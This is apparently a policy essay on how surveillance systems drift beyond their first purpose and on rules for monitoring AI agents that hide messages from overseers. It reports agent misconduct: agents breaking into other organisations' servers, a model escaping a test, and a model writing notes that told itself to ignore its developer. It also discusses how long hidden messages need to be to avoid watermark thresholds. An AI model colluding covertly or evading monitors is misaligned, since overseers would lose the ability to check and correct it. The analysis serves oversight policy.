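Few buyers chose the Clipper chip. They could get encryption without giving American agencies access to their keys, and foreign customers had no reason to trust those agencies. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade the chip's wiretap feature. Each encrypted call included a field that let investigators identify the chip, protected by a 16-bit checksum. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a user trying random fields would need about 42 minutes on average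 to find a false one that the chip accepted. The call would then be encrypted, but investigators would be unable to decrypt it. The government had effectively abandoned the plan by 1996.

The same government was much more successful at securing wiretap access to the phone network. In October 1994 Congress passed a law requiring phone companies to make their networks easy to tap under a court order, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and some internet phone services. Customers who could refuse to buy a Clipper phone had no way to choose a phone company exempt from this law.

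Apple's plan to look for child abuse images on iPhones also failed before launch. In August 2021 the company announced software that would compare each photo with a list of known images before the phone uploaded it to iCloud storage. An account with about 30 matches would go to a human reviewer, who could report it to a child-protection organisation. Apple promised to use only images listed by child-safety groups in at least two countries, and to refuse any government that asked it to search for something else.

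Critics pointed out that the software could not check what kind of image was on the list. So the protection against political use depended on Apple's promise and on whoever supplied the images. Apple postponed the plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it gave a reason close to the critics' argument, that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

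Both cases show that people can stop a monitoring system when the plan is public and needs the cooperation of customers or a company that cares about its reputation. Neither system ever ran on a large scale, so the cases don't show that such a system can stay within its limits.

### Recording what brokers write

The recording of brokers' business messages is a better test because it has gone on for decades. American securities rules require brokerage firms to keep their business communications and supervise staff correspondence, so that regulators can investigate fraud and mistreatment of customers. Since 2018, EU rules have also required investment firms to record phone calls about clients' trades.

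This monitoring began with letters and now covers email, text messages and WhatsApp, including business messages that staff send from their own phones. In December 2021 US regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million because its employees had discussed business on personal devices and the firm had not kept records of it. Regulators later penalised more than 100 firms for similar failures, for a total of over $2 billion. The records also include messages from customers, who are not licensed.

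The duty to record brokers has stayed tied to their job, and regulators have not extended it to everyone who talks about shares. Brokers know about the recording when they take the job and can stop being recorded by leaving. Extending the duty to the public would require a new law and new equipment, since the records are kept in the firms' own systems. A company's AI agents also do a defined job on systems the company controls, so a duty to keep their messages could have similar limits.

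### The EU's plan to scan private messages

EU law generally protects the confidentiality of private messages, including from the companies that carry them. In July 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let webmail and messaging companies scan for child sexual abuse. The European Commission proposed a permanent replacement in May 2022. Its draft would have allowed scanning even of end-to-end encrypted messages, by checking them on the user's device. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament and eventually the member states rejected this. In November 2025 the member states also dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

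Meanwhile, lawmakers extended the temporary exception in 2024, but on 26 March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against a further extension, as the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records. Europol's director had grave concerns about the consequences for investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The exception expired on 3 April, ending the legal permission to scan. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning anyway, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reported.

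In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) sets several limits that Russia's register lacked. Companies may scan for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting child sexual abuse, and may not scan end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it, and companies must publish their error rates. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out what the messages are about. That last condition would probably rule out having a language model read each message for hidden meanings, which is the simplest check on AI agents.

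As of 5 December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on the permanent law. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without a deal on scanning private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes the positions recorded in a leaked German cable of 18 November. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

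Negotiators provisionally agreed in June to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that a draft from Ireland, which chairs the member states' side, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices after all. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament were due on 8 December.

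Supporters of the law have a strong case. Grooming cases reported to the authorities rose twelvefold in three years, according to the Commission, as cited in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, as O’Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. But nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

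The EU has kept its exception to one purpose for five years, but has extended how long it lasts. The exception was meant to last three years. It will now run for nearly seven, with a gap of a few months, and may become permanent. The restriction to one purpose is mostly legal, because software that matches images against a list will find whatever is on the list, as with Apple's plan.

### What separates the cases

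Four features come up repeatedly: a position that traffic must pass through, targets the operator can change without rebuilding anything, secrecy about those targets, and the system's scope, which may be everyone or only people in a particular role.

| Case | Hard to avoid? | Targets easy to change? | Targets secret? | Who it covers | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's register | Yes | Yes | Partly | Everyone | Legal power and justification |
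| Cleanfeed | Yes | Yes | Child abuse list secret, court orders public | BT's customers | Equipment, then legal power |
| Greek wiretaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any Vodafone customer | Equipment |
| Pakistan's firewall | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Everyone | Equipment and its uses |
| Clipper chip | No | Yes, with the keys | Yes, but the plan was public | People who bought it | Nothing |
| Apple's scanning | Only by not using iCloud Photos | Yes | Yes, but the plan was public | iCloud Photos users | Nothing |
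| Brokers' records | Only by breaking the rules | Yes | No | Regulated staff and their contacts | The types of message recorded |
| EU scanning | Only by using encrypted or unscanned services | Yes | Partly | Users of services that scan | The duration |

Nearly every system has targets that are easy to change, so this feature doesn't distinguish the systems that spread from those that didn't. Easily changed targets and a position at a chokepoint make a new use easy to add. Secrecy and universal coverage make it hard to stop. The Greek taps lasted for months because nobody could see them, while a court had to name Newzbin2 in public. Russia's register already covered everyone, so extending it to opposition news required no new equipment and no new group of users.

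A language model that reads every message on a chat platform would have all four features. It would run on the company's servers and cover every user, and the company could change what it looks for by privately editing a sentence of instructions. Re-running an AI agent is a very different check, because it doesn't work on human writing. Logs of a company's agents are in between, because they are tied to a role but the company could easily start logging its employees' messages the same way.

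Each kind of spread also needs a different remedy. Export controls and careful suppliers can slow the spread of equipment, although Pakistan found another supplier. Courts, public hearings and expiry dates can restrain legal powers where governments obey them. Justifications are the hardest to contain, because a government can repeat another government's reasons without equipment or permission. Their effect is also the hardest to measure, since Russia might have blocked opposition sites in 2014 even if no country had ever filtered the internet to protect children.

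### A biased sample

Monitoring systems that keep to their original purpose seldom become famous, as these cases did. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 systems spread to a new purpose, and that those 5 are 20 times as likely as the others to become well known. About half of the well-known systems will then be ones that spread. A list of scandals can therefore show how function creep happens, but not how often.

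The four features make it easier for a system to expand beyond its first purpose, but they don't make this inevitable. Email spam filters have all four: they sit on servers that messages have to pass through, their rules change constantly, those rules are mostly secret, and they cover nearly everyone. Yet in most democracies they have not become tools of political censorship. One reason may be that users can open the spam folder to see what the filter caught, and can change providers if it makes too many mistakes.

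There are also too few cases to separate the effect of each feature from the effect of the kind of government involved. Courts limited the British filter, while Russia's government could rewrite its own limits. Even a full set of design safeguards might not stop a dictatorship from misusing a system, and strong courts might prevent misuse of a system that has no safeguards.

China also poses a problem for the argument because it built the Great Firewall to control political speech from the start, and didn't need a child-protection filter elsewhere to give it the idea or the excuse. If Western companies decided not to build detectors for AI messages, that probably wouldn't stop China from building its own. Smaller states can also buy from China what they can't make themselves, as Geedge's customers have done.

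But these states had foreign help. China bought Western network equipment in the firewall's early years, Pakistan's system began with a Canadian company's products, and Geedge used parts from the United States and France. A working detector for hidden messages would save a censor some research, even if the censor could eventually have done without it. How much research it would save depends on how well it works on human writing.

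## Rules for monitoring AI systems and what they do to users

A legislature that wants to stop AI agents from hiding messages from their overseers could adopt a broad rule or a narrow one. The broad rule would require all text from a language model to be free of hidden messages, or open to a check that would find them. The narrow rule would require a company that runs agents to be able to account for what the agents send one another.

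The journalist who hides a dead man's name in a chat about a wedding breaks the broad rule because a language model wrote the chat. The narrow rule covers only companies that run agents, so it doesn't apply to her.

The broad rule would also restrict more than its wording suggests. Reading the text can't reveal a provably secure message, so a government could enforce the rule only by making AI services record how they pick each token and by banning private models. Criminals would probably keep the private models they already have, but the ban might stop the journalist from ever getting one.

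Supporters of the broad rule can point out that agents sometimes reach computers their developers don't control, as they did at Hugging Face, and that anyone can download a capable model and run it as an agent. The narrow rule covers neither case. But an agent that has broken into a server won't submit its messages for checking, and neither will a fraudster who runs one at home. The broad rule would help against them mainly by giving the police an easier charge to prove, possession of an unapproved model, and dissidents would have a lot to fear from that charge.

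The narrow rule doesn't protect the journalist completely. If she writes her note with a commercial chatbot, the company controls the model and may keep the conversation.

### Reporting what AI systems did

The EU's rules on AI incidents are narrow. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" any serious incident (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, and sometimes to national authorities.

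A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The public doesn't see the reports.

These duties intrude little on users' privacy because they concern what a company's own models did, but they may require too little. The Next Web points out that the posts on the German wiki fit neither category cleanly, since they caused no breach and no measurable harm. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents. The rules probably also wouldn't cover two agents that exchanged hidden messages for months without doing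 any damage.

The law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki, its spokesman said in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

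Since gaining enforcement powers in August 2026, the EU's AI Office has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question also raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

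Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that one subject of the requests was "monitoring how models are used". Most of the people using these models are ordinary customers, so a regulator that presses a company to monitor use more closely may also be pressing it to watch its customers, even when the original problem was an agent in a laboratory.

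The United States has no general federal duty to report AI safety incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident". These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Agents that hid messages from a monitor might qualify, but most collusion would fall well short, because the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

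OpenAI's voluntary framework covers less dramatic behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. The company then publishes the case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their managers decide against disclosure.

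In one of the first cases, a model in training wrote summaries that it would read later and included instructions to itself to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries. A law that required reports only after serious harm would not have covered them, although they are a good example of what an overseer needs to know. But *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI can still withhold incidents because the framework is voluntary.

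Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies to report unauthorised or concealed communication between agents, whether or not it did any harm. Companies would object to reporting a lot of trivial behaviour, such as an agent leaving a note in the wrong folder. Requiring a short notice for minor cases and a full report for repeated ones would reduce the burden, and companies would not have to read any more of their customers' messages.

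### Labels on AI text in the EU

Labelling rules are closer to the broad rule, because a label stays with a text wherever it goes. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (DLA Piper, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency*, 2026).

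*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it must put a hidden watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, because plain text can't carry metadata as an image file can.

In Fleshman's tests, hiding a 32-bit message took 120 to 170 tokens of text, which is below the threshold and would need no watermark. Hiding a 256-bit message took about 640 tokens, which is above it and would need one. A sender could stay below the threshold by splitting the longer message into eight short comments, but these would total 960 to 1,360 tokens.

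Above the threshold, the watermark and the message may need the same random choices. If the watermark's key determines every choice, none is left to carry a message, and text with a hidden message will lack the mark. If the key determines only half of them, the other half can carry the message, but a 256-bit message then needs about 1,280 tokens instead of 640. The mark would also show that an AI wrote the text, which may not matter where many people use AI to write. So a duty to watermark AI text doesn't have to outlaw hidden messages, though it could make the text that carries them longer.

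Under draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026), people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duties. A journalist at work is a professional user, but the duty for professionals covers deepfakes and text published to inform the public, so a private chat with an editor should not need a label.

The developer of her steganography app is in a weaker position. The guidelines apply the marking duty to complete AI systems, even free and open-source ones, but exempt bare models and other components. The app is a complete system that writes cover stories about weddings, so a developer who offered it in the EU would apparently have to mark those stories. The guidelines have limited authority for now because the Commission approved only their content in July. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they apply once the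 Commission formally adopts them.

The guidelines also exclude computer code, a model's written reasoning, and messages that agents send each other without any person seeing them. A chatbot company must therefore mark a long message its chatbot writes for the journalist, but the operator of two colluding agents need not mark their private messages. Excluding those messages is reasonable for a rule meant to stop AI content from deceiving people, but the rule therefore does almost nothing to expose collusion.

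AI systems that the law authorises the police to use in criminal investigations also don't have to mark their output or tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission gives an undercover AI agent as one example.

### What a label records about the user

The European code calls for little identifying data. It encourages companies to record the names of the AI system and the company, along with the time, in a file's metadata, but warns against including private information. Companies may log their systems' output to help recognise it later, but must give users control over the logs and delete them once they have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

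China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, make AI output easier to trace. AI companies must put a visible label on much of what their systems produce and record the company's name or code and a number for the item in the file's metadata. Platforms check the metadata of what people post. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

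The metadata doesn't have to include the user's name. But separate rules, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer this kind of AI to verify users' real identities, for example from a phone number or identity card. An official who finds a file can therefore give the company the file's number and ask who made it.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 1 September 2025 |
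| Mark | Hidden watermark in free-form text over 200 tokens, under the voluntary code | Visible label, plus metadata in files |
| What the mark identifies | That an AI produced it; naming the system, company and time is optional | That an AI produced it, the company, and the item's number |
| Records about the user | The code requires none | Six months of records for content without a visible label; identity checks under separate rules |

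Good arguments support both systems. Labels help people recognise a forged photograph or a fake news report. The EU achieves most of this benefit without linking a text to the user who generated it. A government would need that link to punish individual forgers, but could also use it to trace anonymous critics.

### China's security standard

China's rules for generative AI treat political speech as a security risk. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment. Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has guided these assessments. The standard is based on a February 2024 technical document that lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The other groups include risks such as discrimination, theft of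 trade secrets, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

The 2024 document also describes how to test for these risks. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and answer at least 95% of those on another. The second list covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

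The political items in the standard come from rules more than 20 years older. In 2000, when nobody was proposing safety tests for chatbots, China's government banned websites from publishing material that subverted state power or undermined national unity. This history suggests that the censorship did not grow out of safety rules. The political bans would still apply if officials deleted every other risk from the standard, and officials could remove the political risks and keep most of a useful safety standard.

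The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a standard about *anquan* could cover threats to the state under the word's ordinary meaning. This looks more like censorship described as safety than like safety rules that went wrong.

But the safety concerns are also real. The 2024 document urged companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make biological weapons. A filter that protects people's medical records is worth having in any country. However, companies test for these risks and for political content together and block both with the same filters, so better technology for the legitimate purposes will usually serve the political ones too.

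Regulating AI systems can merge with controlling their users, as the treatment of Maple AI shows. This chatbot app encrypts conversations so that its own makers can't read them. China's internet regulator had it removed from Apple's Chinese app store because of its "capacity for social mobilization", according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025). Chinese law uses almost the same phrase to define which AI services need a security assessment. The reported complaint was about what people might do with the app and included no example of a harmful answer.

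### What AI companies learn about their users

Companies outside China also read what people write to their models, often to find faults in the models. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI uses AI "judges" to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where a user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This is a sensible way to catch manipulative or upsetting behavior that a laboratory test could easily miss, but it also means that software singles out conversations in which people were distressed.

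Other reviews, like the self-assessments that Anthropic has Claude write, look for misuse by customers. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and the Iranians published nearly 100 articles under seven invented journalists' names.

The case for such bans is strong, since the operators were deceiving the public and OpenAI's penalty was to close their accounts. But exiled activists also write under false names, hide their locations, and publish political material in coordinated bursts. A reviewer has to distinguish them from deceptive operators using evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. A company can reduce the risk of banning activists by mistake if it bases its decisions on proof of deception or state backing and lets users appeal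 to someone who wasn't involved in the ban.

Some reviews end with a report to the police. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might report users who appeared to pose an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but not those who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that, several months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it had banned the shooter's account and decided not to alert the police. That case makes it hard to argue that a company should never report anyone.

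The danger to users depends heavily on what the law makes a crime. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for it. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI companies to report users who engage in illegal activity, which in China can include inciting subversion. A company whose policy everywhere is to report whatever local law forbids will report violent criminals in one country and dissidents in another. Reporting only a short list of crimes that threaten someone's life would avoid most of this, although a government could order the company to report more.

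Identity checks make the consequences of monitoring more serious for users, because a company that knows a user's name can be forced to reveal it. In 2025 OpenAI began asking developers for government identification before they could use its latest models through its API. It said it did this because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. Without some check, a banned developer can quickly open another account.

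The Human Rights Foundation objects that the requirement forces dissidents to choose between the best technology and their own safety. It expects authoritarian governments to ask OpenAI for users' data, as they ask other large companies. The Foundation advises people at risk to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots, use encrypted services, or run models on their own machines. It also mentions Routstr, a marketplace where people can pay for AI models without giving their names.

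Routstr would be equally useful to the banned Iranian operators. No anonymous service can admit only honest users, so whether to allow anonymous use depends on how much damage a dishonest user could do. Identity checks seem easier to justify for access to a model's hacking abilities than for help with a letter. A company could have an outside firm confirm that a user's identity document is genuine and then delete it, though users would have to trust that firm.

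### Duties for whoever controls the model

The AI Act already distinguishes between companies that provide AI systems, organisations that use them professionally, and private individuals. Lawmakers could use the same categories for a rule against secret collusion. The first two groups would have to account for their agents' messages, and people writing on their own behalf would have no new duties.

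AI personal assistants don't fit this scheme well. An agent that books someone's travel and answers their email usually runs on a company's computers, so the company controls the model, but the correspondence is private. If the company must log every message its agents send, it will accumulate detailed records of its customers' private lives.

The company could instead re-run a sample of the assistant's messages automatically to check whether the software chose the words as it was supposed to. Staff would see only the result, and would open a conversation only if the check failed. This wouldn't catch a code that the model composed itself, so the company would be accepting some risk of collusion to protect its customers' privacy. That seems acceptable for an assistant that arranges dinner, but less so for one that manages a bank's payments.

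### Limits on purpose and retention

Under the European code, a company that checks an uploaded text for a watermark may normally use the text only for that check, and must delete it immediately afterwards. Lawmakers could apply the same terms to any system that examines AI agents' messages but also picks up messages from people.

Investigators would object that collusion can take a long time to discover, so strict deletion rules could destroy the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. METR needed the full records to produce its findings on the July attack, which it published about six weeks after the attack began. OpenAI had already lost the agents' earlier message board when it rebuilt the store.

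A company can largely avoid this conflict by storing the two kinds of record separately. It could keep messages between its own agents for a year or more, and delete customers' messages within days unless they are part of an open investigation. If an agent's log quotes a customer, the company could use software to remove names before storing the log, though the software would make mistakes.

Deletion protects people even if a government repeals or ignores a purpose limit, because the government can then search only the data the company has kept.

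### Checking the source before the text

An overseer can start by restricting where agents write and logging what they write, then re-run the model or examine its reasoning, and have another model read the messages only if doubts remain. The earlier steps are of little use against people who type their own messages, so improving them helps a censor less than it helps an overseer of AI agents.

But the earlier steps can miss codes a model composes itself, and they work poorly when agents from several companies deal with one another. An overseer who never read the text would give up one of the easiest ways to catch careless agents.

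A company can still limit the monitoring software's access by installing it only on the channel between its agents, with no connection to staff email or customer chats. This safeguard is partial, because an employer could later connect the software to everything. But that would take a deliberate decision, and a law could require the company to tell the people affected.

### Who should get the detectors

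Researchers could also keep their detectors private. The European code allows something similar for text watermarks. Because these watermarks are unreliable, companies may give only verified experts access to the detectors. These experts include researchers, journalists and civil society groups, but also the police, so the restriction doesn't protect a dissident whose main worry is the police.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from testing a detector and finding its errors, and a faulty detector might lead to an innocent person's arrest. Secrecy wouldn't stop a well-funded state from building its own detector, though it would deny smaller states a free one.

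Whether researchers should publish a detector probably depends on how it works. Publishing software that re-runs a model does almost no harm, because the software doesn't work on text that a person typed. A program trained to recognise the coded language that people invent on social media would directly help censors and do little to catch AI agents. Researchers could publish its error rates and let a few independent groups test it, but keep the program private.

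### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging what they do. An identifier could tell a website that its visitor is an agent and which company is responsible for it. Identifiers might have led the German wiki's moderator to OpenAI in a day.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission's guidelines already require companies to design agents to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to deal directly with people. But an agent could comply without revealing whose it is.

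Chan and colleagues themselves warned that these measures could harm privacy and concentrate power. A log of everything an assistant did for someone may show which doctor they saw and which newspaper they subscribed to. If a few companies hold all such logs, governments know where to ask for them. Where courts are independent, one safeguard is to make the identifier a number that only the agent's operator can link to a customer, and to require a court order before the operator reveals who the customer is.

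Identifiers could also make it harder for people to read websites anonymously. An agent can avoid attention by leaving its identifier off, so websites may start to refuse any visitor who can't prove that they are either a registered agent or a real person. An anonymous reader would then have to show identification to open a page. Websites could avoid this by asking for proof only when a visitor tries to do something risky, such as transferring money or uploading software.

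### Models that people run at home

A model running on the journalist's own laptop protects her the most and is the hardest case for regulators. No company keeps her prompts or adds a watermark to the output. The Commission encourages developers of open models to build marking in, but a skilled user can usually remove it from a downloaded model.

People can also use downloadable models to run agents that nobody supervises. The best of these models are only some months behind the best private ones, so a rule that ignores them leaves out systems as capable as those recently at the frontier.

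But there are two different dangers. The first is that a fraudster tells AI agents running on a home computer to coordinate secretly. These agents are doing what their operator wants, and the police can investigate the crime as they would any other fraud. The agents also have to act on other people's systems to do much damage. A bank or software store can require identifiers and keep logs without knowing what is on anyone's laptop.

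The other danger is that agents a user runs at home collude against her. In that case she is the overseer, and she already has the model, prompts and random numbers needed to reproduce their messages. Developers could give her software that does this and warns her if the words don't match, and nobody else would need to see the messages.
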